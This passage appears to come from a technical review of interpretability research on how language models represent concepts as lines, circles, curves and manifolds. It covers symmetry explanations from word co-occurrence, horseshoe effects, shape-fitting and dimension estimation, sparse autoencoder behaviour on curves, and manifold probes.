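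*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for unstated quantities in Gemma-2-9B by grouping SAE features whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar solid shape. Thirteen groups looked promising. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. This was not true of any of the three random groups. Only one of the five scored higher on steering than every random group (0.42, against 0.36 for the best random group). That group seems to represent whether a text is in the first, second or third person, but an automated evaluator couldn't recognise the second-person corner. This is weak evidence, though the search was much harder than the one in Mess3.

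### Estimating a distribution from samples

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studied a pretrained model's beliefs using a task with a known right answer. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve), without stating its mean μ or its standard deviation σ, a measure of spread. The model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so they could plot its probabilities for the next number as a curve and compare it with the true one. After about 100 numbers, the two curves matched closely.

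When σ stayed at 100 and μ went from 300 to 700, the average activations for the different distributions followed a smooth curve. When μ stayed at 500 and σ went from 20 to 200, they followed another curve, roughly at right angles to the first. Linear probes could distinguish nine values of μ with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 was worse at separating neighbouring values further along the curve, so no single direction tracks the mean over the whole range.

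The model also revises its estimate when the source changes. Sarfati and colleagues gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched to a mean of 700. The predicted mean soon settled near 700, while the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. An observer who assumed that the source never changes would average all the numbers seen so far, and 300 numbers after the switch would still predict a mean of about 392 and a standard deviation of about 196. The model adapted much faster than this, and faster still when the source kept switching back and forth.

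To test steering, Sarfati and colleagues took last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and tried to turn them into activations for a mean of 500, while keeping σ at 100. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 raised the predicted mean but also made the predicted distribution much wider. Moving along a smooth curve fitted through the averages for the intermediate means kept the spread close to 100. Steering with the difference between two probe directions also widened the distribution. Following the gradual change in the probes' directions largely avoided this widening, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

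The wider spread isn't an inevitable result of taking a straight path. Apart from the rescaling before the model scores its tokens, an activation halfway between two others gives each number the average of its two scores. If those scores followed the bell curves for 300 and 700 exactly, their average would be the bell curve for 500 with the same spread:

½[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] = (x − 500)² + 200²,

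and the constant 200² makes no difference to the probabilities. Presumably the model's scores fall off less steeply than a true bell curve far from the mean. Averaging them then leaves too much probability at the edges. How much harm a straight path does thus depends on how the later steps turn activations into output, as well as on how curved the path between the averages is.

The mean (μ) and spread (σ) also interact. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activation for a new pair of values by adding the shift for μ to the shift for σ, as a mixture of manifolds would allow, but the result didn't match the real average activations. The steering experiments are limited evidence that the model uses these curves, because they changed activations that feed almost directly into the token scores, so some change in the prediction was expected. They show which changes produce a sensible distribution,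 but not whether earlier layers use the estimated mean and spread to compute anything else.

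## Why do related concepts form lines, circles and curves?

The months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, even though three different companies trained these models. All three learned from language in which a passage that mentions December is more likely to mention January than July. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that regularities like this are enough to produce circles and curves, even in word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models.

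### From word counts to coordinates

Word2vec, a well-known program for computing word embeddings, learns only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i. If two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure the association between them as

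Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

This is 0 for unrelated words, positive for words that occur together more often than expected by chance, and always between −2 and 2. For a pair that occurs together twice as often as expected, it is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

In effect, word2vec looks for vectors whose inner products match the table M as closely as possible. One can calculate such vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one for each word, that keeps its shape when M multiplies it and only grows or shrinks by some factor, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector, scaled to length 1, supplies one coordinate for every word, which is the word's number in the pattern times the square root of the eigenvalue. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues therefore spread the words out the most. (Nava and Wyart use the same link between co-occurrence and eigenvectors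 to explain category trees.)

Karkada and colleagues then assume a symmetry. They give each word a position x, such as a month's place in the year, and suppose that

Mᵢⱼ = C(distance between xᵢ and xⱼ),

where C is the same function for every pair. The association between January and February then equals the one between June and July. In English Wikipedia this is approximately true of months and of years, and the association falls off roughly exponentially as the gap grows.

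### Four seasons on a circle

Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.4 with the seasons before and after it, and 0.1 with the opposite season. Winter's row of M, in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, is (1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4). Each later row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. M has four eigenvectors.

| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
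|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 |

The first pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so it vanishes when PCA subtracts the average vector. The next two are a cosine and a sine wave with one cycle per year. Scaled to length 1 and multiplied by √0.9, they place the seasons on a circle, with winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). The last pattern adds a third coordinate, 0.27 for winter and summer and −0.27 for spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. The circle accounts for 86% of the variance left after the subtraction (1.8 of 2.1 units). Karkada and colleagues, who compare the saddle to a Pringle, found the same shape for the twelve months.

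The waves come from the symmetry, and the particular associations only determine the eigenvalues. Multiplying a pattern by M replaces each word's value with a weighted sum of all the values, where the weights depend only on distance. For a wave, this means adding up weighted, shifted copies of it, which gives another wave of the same frequency. Slow waves usually have the largest eigenvalues because neighbouring words have similar values that add up, while in a fast wave they partly cancel.

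### Sequences with two ends

In a longer closed sequence, the components come in cosine and sine pairs that complete one cycle, two cycles and so on over the sequence. If the association falls off exponentially, the eigenvalue of the nth pair is roughly proportional to 1/(1 + π²n²σ²), where σ is the gap at which the association has dropped to 37% of its peak, measured as a fraction of half the sequence's length.

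Historical years don't form a cycle. Let x run from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last, with an association of e^(−gap/σ). For a long sequence, the components are now

sin(k₁x), cos(k₂x), sin(k₃x), cos(k₄x), …

with a constant subtracted from each cosine so that it averages zero. The waves have to fit the two ends, so they don't complete whole numbers of cycles. With σ = 2, for example, the first and last years have an association of 37%, k₁ is about 1.84 and k₂ about 3.19. The first component rises over most of the range and turns back slightly near the ends. The second is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotted against each other, they form an arch, and the faster waves add ripples.

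The curve that Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts ripples in the same way. Their explanation is compatible with this one, since both involve compressing a table of similarities into a few dimensions. But Karkada and colleagues' proofs don't cover character counts, because these aren't words that occur near one another in text.

For the years 1700 to 2020, embeddings trained on Wikipedia closely followed the predicted waves. The curves had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in unusual detail. Activations in the language model Gemma 2 2B formed a similar curve, but those for 1735 and 1835 were also alike because Gemma reads each digit as a separate token. The embedding of "May" was in the wrong place because the word is also a verb. When a prompt made it clear that "May" was a month, its activations in Gemma moved back towards the circle of months over successive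 layers.

### Why a weighted sum can recover dates and places

Sine waves can add up to a straight line. For x between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π) [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …].

The waves are coordinates of the embedding, so a linear probe can compute this sum. The first wave alone gives an R² of 0.61, the first two give 0.76 and the first three give 0.83. These figures are for a closed sequence, where the date jumps back at the end of each cycle. A sequence with two ends is easier to fit because it has no such jump. In the example with σ = 2, the first component alone predicts the year with an R² of 0.97, even though the years lie on an arch. Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes for dates may have worked for the same reason.

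The same argument works in two dimensions. If the association between two American states depends only on how far apart they are, the main components should be slow waves across the map. Karkada and colleagues found such waves in word embeddings, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma 2 2B. They left out Gemma's first component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. Representing places takes more components than representing dates. Their bound implies that halving the squared error takes about twice as many components for dates and about four times as many for places.

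They also trained probes on 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020 and tested them on the others. As they added components, the error on the training years fell to almost nothing, but the error on the test years peaked sharply at around 60 components, where the probe had as many inputs as training examples. A penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, removed this peak.

### A month circle without the months

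Karkada and colleagues tested how much the circle depends on months occurring together by setting the association between every pair of months to zero. They recomputed the embeddings, using 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months, excluding "May", still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between their embeddings came close to the deleted associations.

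Other words had preserved the information about the order of the months. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Each word i has its own season tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

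P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is largest at zero. Averaged over the year, the association between two words depends only on the gap between their seasons, so the symmetry follows from the hidden variable and no longer needs to be assumed. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries of the table. With enough seasonal words, it therefore barely affects the strongest waves.

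Limiting the number of dimensions also helps the embeddings recover the circle. With 1,000 dimensions, they can capture only the strongest patterns, which include the seasonal waves, whereas with 25,000 they could reproduce the deleted entries as zeros. Karkada and colleagues tried the deletion only on word embeddings, so we don't know whether a language model trained on such text would also recover the circle.

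### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the result to other symmetries. The theory starts from a group, a set of rearrangements that one can combine and undo, such as all the shifts of the months around the year. If these rearrangements leave the association table unchanged, the coordinates of the embeddings come from the group's irreducible representations, which describe the smallest families of patterns that the rearrangements mix only with one another. For example, shifting the months turns a cosine wave into a mixture of the cosine and sine waves of the same frequency, so each such pair is one family.

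One test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving all the chords up by the same interval changes the associations between them little, as does turning them upside down, which swaps major and minor. A table of associations that obeys these symmetries exactly needs only 19 separate numbers instead of 300, yet accounts for 82% of the variation in the actual table. The theory then predicts a circle of major chords interleaved with a circle of minor ones. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the actual embeddings, and the chords followed the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory.

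The theory also offers an explanation for the sphere of stars that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the components are spherical harmonics, which are waves on the surface of a sphere. The three slowest give the sphere itself. The faster ones, which are the equivalent of the ripples on a curve, come in families of five, seven and so on. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and found the first three families in the predicted order in five of the seven models.

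To check whether text could supply this structure, Storan and colleagues searched 24 astronomy books and kept four in which objects close together in the sky also tended to occur together in the text. Embeddings from these four books, about 131,000 tokens, placed the objects on a rough sphere. Their average cosine similarity with the true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling the objects and 0.92 for the language model Mistral Large 2. Choosing the books this way makes a sphere more likely, so the result mainly shows that suitable text exists. A Wikipedia sample 130 times as long had no detectable correlation between closeness in the sky and co-occurrence in the text.

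### Why yes-or-no concepts form lines

The symmetry results apply to concepts with many values. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) study concepts with two values and ask why "king" minus "queen" points in the same direction as "man" minus "woman". In their simplified setting, every token stands for a list of yes-or-no concepts, and each context determines some of them and leaves others open.

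The prompt "The ruler of a kingdom is a" leaves the gender of the next word open. Suppose that, in all such contexts, a trained model gives the same odds of male to female regardless of the word's other concepts, so the odds of "king" to "queen" equal the odds of "man" to "woman". Then, for every such context activation λ, the score difference λ·(γ("king") − γ("queen")) equals λ·(γ("man") − γ("woman")). The two vector differences must therefore be the same, except in directions orthogonal to all of these activations.

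In other contexts the gender is clear, so the wrong word should have a probability of zero. Scores can only bring the probability close to zero, so training keeps making the difference vectors longer. Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step, also turns all the difference vectors for a concept towards one direction. This direction separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin, so it is the same for every pair of words.

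Because the argument depends on the training objective, it applies to any architecture that scores tokens in this way. But the proof about gradient descent covers only a simplified part of training, in which the context vectors stay fixed. Jiang and colleagues also assume that every combination of concepts has its own token. Their simulations trained both sets of vectors and still produced linear representations, even with randomly chosen probabilities. Like Park and colleagues' theorems, these results cover only the last step of the model.

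### What distance along a curve means

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, leave the training data aside and ask how distances between vectors relate to distances between concept values. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them, such as the years of a century and the number of years between them. Each value has a vector of length 1. They make two hypotheses:

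- Values and vectors correspond one to one, and the correspondence is continuous, so a small change in the value makes only a small change in the vector.
- For nearby values, the cosine similarity of the vectors is g(d²), where d is the distance between the values and g is a smooth function that decreases at zero.

The first hypothesis determines the general shape. A cycle has to become a loop, and a range with two ends has to become a curve that doesn't cross itself, but either can bend and stretch. The second controls the stretching. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, and for small d the similarity is about 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. A small step d through the values therefore moves the vector by about √(−2g′(0)) × d. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem:

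length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the path through the values.

Distances along the curve are therefore proportional to distances between values. Straight-line distances between far-apart points may not be, because a straight line cuts across the curve's bends.

For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distance along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. The evidence for colours was weaker. In GPT-2, twentieth-century years were in almost perfect order along their curve, but distance along it didn't match the number of years between them, because recent years were further apart. When Modell and colleagues measured time as log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, the correlation with distance was 0.99. On this scale, the gap between 1989 and 1999 is more than four times the gap between 1900 and 1910.

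This stretching conflicts with the symmetry that Karkada and colleagues assume, under which a ten-year gap should look the same anywhere in the century. Modell and colleagues also chose the logarithm after the first scale had failed, which weakens the evidence from its better fit. Any smooth curve passes the test if researchers can define distance as length along the curve. The logarithmic scale is still simple and plausible, since people write more about recent years, but it needs testing on other models.

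Modell and colleagues also suggest why a curve might use more directions than it needs. The later layers of a network largely take weighted sums. If a model stores a value z only as z, a weighted sum can distinguish high values from low ones but can't pick out middle values. If the model also stores z², later layers can compute 1 − z², which is largest at z = 0 and falls on both sides. A curve that bends through more directions lets later layers compute more functions of z, so the bends could be useful even if they began as a by-product of word statistics.

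### Almost any smooth order makes an arch

Statisticians knew about these arches long before language models existed, and call them the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed the effect in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, using 669 votes from 2005 in the US House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of 401 members disagreed, and plotted the members using multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party, and were ordered roughly by ideology along each.

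Diaconis and colleagues show why this happens when the points are evenly spaced along a line. The method would return a straight line if it had all the exact distances, but when it treats all large distances as nearly equal, the two ends can't be far enough apart and the line bends. They modelled this with the same exponential function that Karkada and colleagues use for sequences with two ends, and got the same sine and cosine. Archaeologists, psychologists and ecologists had already seen the effect. In one survey of Belgium, the horseshoe closely followed altitude.

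An arch can appear even when the path has no overall direction. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) studied a point that takes random steps in a space with far more dimensions than there are steps. They proved that, for a long walk, the kth principal component is a cosine wave with k half-cycles and accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. These two components form an exact parabola when plotted against each other, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the prediction closely.

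Researchers in other fields have also had to avoid misreading such patterns. Neighbouring populations tend to have similar genes, and Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) note in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* that this alone creates waves in maps of genetic variation, which can obscure signs of real migrations. According to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, if many neurons in a brain recording respond with the same bell-shaped signal at slightly different times, PCA finds extra components that look like additional signals but come only from the differences in timing.

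The order along an arch may also differ from the variable a researcher has in mind. Two Republicans in the House data, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, each took the liberal side in 3 of the 20 votes that an advocacy group used for its ratings. They were far apart on the horseshoe, at ranks 248 and 373, because they never took the liberal side in the same vote.

An arch in a plot of activations is good evidence that inputs close together in some order have similar activations, but weak evidence that the model has a special mechanism for tracking that order. The case for the calendar circles is stronger, because Karkada and colleagues predicted the relative sizes of the waves from word counts, and Engels and colleagues changed a model's answers by moving its activations around the circle. Rulli and colleagues report a parabola for denoising progress, but activations that merely drifted as a model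 filled in the text could also produce one.

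## How are subspaces and manifolds found and measured?

Researchers found most of the circles and curves described so far by averaging the activations for each value of a variable and applying PCA to the averages.

### Averages and the spread around them

This recipe describes the averages, and individual activations may look quite different. Suppose a variable has three values whose average activations lie at −1, 0 and 1 along one axis, while individual activations scatter around those averages with a variance of 1 along each of 100 other axes. In PCA on the averages, one component accounts for all the variance. Among the individual activations, that axis accounts for only 0.67 of a total variance of 100.67, or about 0.7%.

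In their work on ordinal scales, Bassi and Tomar warn that one dominant component among the averages is necessary but not sufficient for individual tokens to lie near a curve, because the activations for a single value could form several separate clumps. They also replaced each token's component in the top three directions with that of a token with a different value. This lowered a probe's accuracy more than 28 times as much as doing the same with three random directions. The information the probe relies on is therefore concentrated in the top three directions, but this test doesn't show whether the model uses it.

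In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers computed an average activation for each of several hundred roles that a model can play. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance among these averages, but only 19–34% of the variance across almost 19,000 ordinary chat responses. The remaining variance in the responses probably reflects what they were about and how they were phrased.

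Applying PCA to individual activations avoids this problem, but PCA finds the directions that vary most, so it can miss information that accounts for little of the variance. *Fresh in memory* (2025) tested whether activations show if a model learned something earlier or later in training. A linear probe could tell the two groups apart, but they overlapped completely in a plot of the first two components, which explained less than 7% and 6% of the variance. The lack of a pattern in a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack the information. A visible pattern can also mislead, because almost any smooth ordering produces an arch.

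### Scoring one shape against another

Someone who expects a circle may see one in a loose ring of points. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, replaced visual judgement with a score. The researcher first chooses a shape and works out how far apart any two values should be on it. If dates run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, and δ is the gap between two dates, their distance on a line is δ. On a circle of radius 1 it is

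d = 2 sin(π × the smaller of δ and 1 − δ).

The first and last days of the year are 1 apart on the line and 0 apart on the circle. The method then searches for a linear map W, from the activations to three dimensions, that reproduces these distances as closely as possible. Finally, it measures the remaining error, called the stress, on activations that it didn't use for the fit:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²,

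where the sums run over all pairs of activations xᵢ and xⱼ. A stress of 0 is a perfect fit. Tiblias and colleagues repeated this for seven candidates, including a line, a logarithmic line, a semicircle, a circle and a set of equally distant clusters, and kept the one with the lowest stress.

Their prompts described three people doing something at different times and ended with a cue such as "The oldest is". Dates fitted a circle best, durations a logarithmic line, and notable events of the twentieth century a semicircle. These results were largely the same in models from three families and in Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The shape also depended on the cue. When the prompt ended with "The only one born in summer is", the activations at its last token fitted clusters better than a circle. In a separate test with the world's cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map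 in all three models tested. This adds to Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that linear probes can read latitude and longitude.

The method found a much poorer fit when labels were randomly shuffled, with the score for durations (−log S, where higher is better) falling from between 2.2 and 2.6 to about 0.5. Adding noise to two of the directions it found for dates lowered a model's accuracy, while adding noise to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

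But a low stress only means that some linear map can produce the shape, and other linear maps may produce different shapes from the same activations. Let t be the date from 0 to 1, and suppose the activation contains the three numbers cos 2πt, sin 2πt and t. A map that keeps the first two numbers gives a perfect circle, and a map that keeps only t gives a perfect line. Both shapes have zero stress, so there is no single shape that the model "really" uses here.

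The scores of competing shapes were often close. Tiblias and colleagues resampled their data 500 times to establish a winner for each task. Resampling can show that a ranking is stable, but a stable ranking can still rest on small differences. They suggest that models may hold several valid shapes at once. The winner is also only the best of the shapes tested. The logarithmic line has a further problem, because the durations in the prompts were spaced logarithmically, from a day to several years.

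### Estimating dimension from distances

Estimates of intrinsic dimension need no labels and no candidate shape, only the distances between neighbouring points. One common method compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to the second nearest, r₂. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the dth power of its radius. If the points are evenly spread in a small region, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that it is more than m times closer than the second is

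P(r₂/r₁ > m) = 1/mᵈ.

On a line, there is a 50% chance that a point's second-nearest neighbour is at least twice as far away as its nearest. The chance is 25% on a flat surface and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. If r₁ and r₂ are the distances to the two neighbours, the average of log(r₂/r₁) in d dimensions is 1/d, so researchers estimate d by dividing 1 by the average they observe. In 20 dimensions the second neighbour is typically only about 5% further away than the first, so small errors in the distances affect the estimate a lot. A newer estimator compares more distant neighbours to reduce this sensitivity.

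In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi applied three such estimators to 28 models answering multiple-choice questions, at the last token of each prompt. They estimated the dimension of the updates that the feed-forward part of each layer adds to the residual stream. It rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. The dimension of the residual stream itself changed more gradually.

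Joshi and colleagues also applied the model's final scoring step to the activations of every layer, to see where the right answer first appeared. On science and mathematics questions, the sharpest rise in accuracy always came after the peak in dimension. They suggest that the model compresses its activations just before it commits to an answer, but they describe the evidence as correlational. In their arithmetic results, however, accuracy in the larger Pythia models began to rise after a low point in the dimension of the residual stream, so a peak isn't a general sign that a model is about to commit to an answer.

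These estimators assume that all the points lie on a single manifold and that their density hardly changes between neighbours. The estimated dimension also depends on scale. A coil of thick wire looks three-dimensional at distances smaller than the wire's thickness, like a line at somewhat larger distances, and like the surface of a tube from far away, where the turns blur together. Noise in activations acts like the wire's thickness and raises the estimate at short range. Even a reliable estimate wouldn't identify what varies, since two layers could both have a dimension of 15 and represent entirely different things.

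### What a sparse autoencoder does to a curve

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes when an SAE, which builds everything from single directions, is used to represent an additive mixture of manifolds.

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of directions spans the manifold's subspace, and the whole group is active on every point. For the weekday circle, two directions would be enough. (An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so it would also have to subtract a constant. With (1, 1) as the constant, Tuesday's point (0.62, 0.78) needs strengths of 1.62 and 1.78.)
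- **Shattering:** each direction detects one stretch of the manifold, such as Tuesday, and is silent elsewhere.
- **Dilution:** many directions with overlapping ranges cover the manifold, and several redundant ones are active at any point.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which local detectors cover the shape piece by piece. An SAE can reconstruct activations well in all three cases, so you can't tell from a low reconstruction error which one has occurred.

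Bhalla and colleagues prove that an SAE can capture a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace if k of its directions span that subspace, the reconstruction is accurate, and every pair of directions has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). That limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a coiled spring. The proof assumes an idealised way of choosing the strengths and assumes that training has already found suitable directions, which is the difficult part.

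To see what training finds, they built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes such as circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each data point had 128 numbers and was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds. They trained SAEs with 512 directions and varied how many could be active at once, from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they kept only as many directions as its subspace has dimensions and measured how much of that manifold's contribution to the data these directions could reconstruct.

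The score was highest with about four active directions. Unrelated manifolds shared directions when fewer were active, and the SAE diluted each manifold when many more were. Even at the best setting, the SAE can't have captured the manifolds fully. The eight shapes need about 2.6 directions each on average, so four manifolds need about ten, but the SAE was limited to four active directions.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions each, and examined concepts such as colour, temperature, age, weekday and year. PCA described the shapes of these concepts with a few components, but the SAEs needed far more directions before their reconstruction stopped improving, which places them in the dilution regime. For years, most of the SAEs had some directions that tracked the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that tracked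 the decade. A researcher who looked at only one of these directions would be unlikely to recognise the curve.

Dilution may also explain why SAEs trained on the same model often learn different directions, since many different sets of directions can tile the same curve. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs, the individual directions matched poorly, but the strengths that the SAEs assigned along a given manifold agreed well.

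To recover the curve, researchers have to work out which directions belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped them by cosine similarity, which found the calendar circles but isn't reliable in general. Two directions that together capture a plane may be at right angles, and directions that each cover a small part of a circle point opposite ways when those parts are on opposite sides. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at when the directions are active. Directions that jointly capture a manifold are active together, while directions that split it into small pieces almost never are, and either pattern is evidence that the directions belong together.

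Simple counts of joint activity can mislead, because two directions may coincide only through a third. "Beach" and "sunscreen" might occur together just because both occur with "summer". To separate direct links from indirect ones, Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the Ising model from physics. Let sᵢ be 1 when direction i is active and −1 when it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity s a probability

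p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if directions i and j tend to be active together, negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active, and zero if they are unrelated once the model has accounted for all the other directions. A small group with positive couplings suggests capture, a large group with negative couplings suggests shattering, and a large group with both suggests dilution.

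They compared five measures of relatedness on colours, weekdays and temperature, using the three best directions for each. The couplings separated the three concepts clearly, as did a simpler measure, the probability that one direction is active given that another is, but cosine similarity did not. The test was small, with only nine directions, which were chosen with the help of labels. A search without labels recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one that seems to track measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

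*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested such grouping on similar artificial data, half of it straight lines. The best single SAE direction for each concept had an average R² of 0.36. Two methods of grouping directions by their activity raised this to 0.60 and 0.65, but only to 0.41 and 0.59 when some concepts tended to occur together. In that case, co-activation reflects which concepts occur together in the data as well as the shape of the representation.

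Jerpelea and Ananthram compared this with a method from *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which replaces the SAE's single directions with blocks, each a small subspace that is active or inactive as a whole. Three-dimensional blocks scored 0.77 whether or not the concepts were correlated. Some manifolds were still split between two blocks, usually at nearly right angles to each other, and they don't fully understand why. Making overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. On real vision models, most features were still spread over several blocks.

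### Learning which functions a probe can read

A researcher who has labels can avoid the grouping problem. An ordinary linear probe for dates tests whether a weighted sum of the activation predicts the year. Modell's Manifold Probe, introduced in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), instead finds the functions of the year that a weighted sum predicts best, then infers the shape of the representation from them. It builds on *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, in which Yocum, Allen and colleagues proved that this shape determines exactly which functions a linear probe can read.

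For activations x with known values z, it first looks for a function f, weights w and a constant b that minimise the average of

(f(z) − w·x − b)².

The function has to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would fit perfectly. Penalties on large weights and on rapid wiggles guard against overfitting. The probe then finds the next best function among those uncorrelated with the ones it already has, and so on. Next, it uses regression to find the vector uₖ by which the activations move when the kth function rises by 1. The estimated manifold is

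φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z).

For a circle, the functions would be a cosine and a sine, and the vectors would be the two axes of its plane. The weights w and the vectors u can differ for the same reason probes differ from steering vectors.

Modell applied this to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the United States. The most predictable function of the release date was almost the year itself, so an ordinary probe would have found it. Other functions of the date were also predictable, and some combinations of the first five picked out individual decades. For places, the most predictable function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude, so an ordinary probe for those coordinates would have missed it. Combinations of the first 32 functions often picked out single states. Adding scaled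 points from the time curve to the activations moved the model's answers towards a chosen year with some success, as long as they were added early enough in the network.

The Manifold Probe assumes that an activation is the sum of φ(z) and other content that is independent of z. If the older works in a dataset were mostly songs and the newer ones mostly films, the estimated time curve would include the difference between songs and films. Averages have the same weakness, but the probe needs fewer examples of each value because it pools neighbouring values. It still needs many examples in total, perhaps tens of thousands for a large model. With less data, Modell suggests reducing the activations with PCA first, but this could discard low-variance signals like the one *Fresh in memory* found.

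### Separating straight parts from curved ones

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs neither labels nor a list of shapes. The tangent space at a point on a manifold is the flat space of directions in which a very short step stays on the manifold. On a ray from the origin, the tangent runs along the vector from the origin to the point, because strengthening a feature moves the activation further in the same direction. On a circle centered on the origin, the tangent is perpendicular to that vector.

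The sentence about Tuesday with a sentiment of 2 had the activation (0.62, 0.78, 2). From there, the activation can move around the circle, in the direction (−0.78, 0.62, 0), or along the sentiment axis, (0, 0, 1). Its inner products with these directions are 0 and 2, so projecting it onto the tangent space they span gives (0, 0, 2), which is the sentiment. The remainder, (0.62, 0.78, 0), is the day. The projection separates the straight component from the curved one without either being specified in advance.

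In a real model, a researcher has to estimate the tangent space. One way is to apply PCA to an activation's nearest neighbours in the same layer. The other is to calculate how small changes between neighbouring token embeddings would alter the activation at a later layer.

Mackey and colleagues tested both estimates on a small network trained to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a list of eight numbers, most of them zero. The network used two circles for the addition and straight directions for the list. With the token-based estimate, keeping only the tangent part preserved the list almost perfectly but reduced addition to chance. Keeping only the remainder preserved addition but badly damaged the list. The nearest-neighbour estimate worked less well because neighbouring activations often had different features active.

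They then applied the token-based version to Qwen 2.5 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. To measure what each part contained, they used a linear readout that converts an intermediate activation into token scores, based on how changes at that layer affect the last layer on average. They recorded how highly this readout ranked the expected token in six sets of test prompts. For Qwen, the tangent part gave better rankings than the whole activation on five sets and matched it on the poetry set. For OLMo and Llama, the tangent part did better on prompts about translation, misspellings and word associations, and the remainder did worse.

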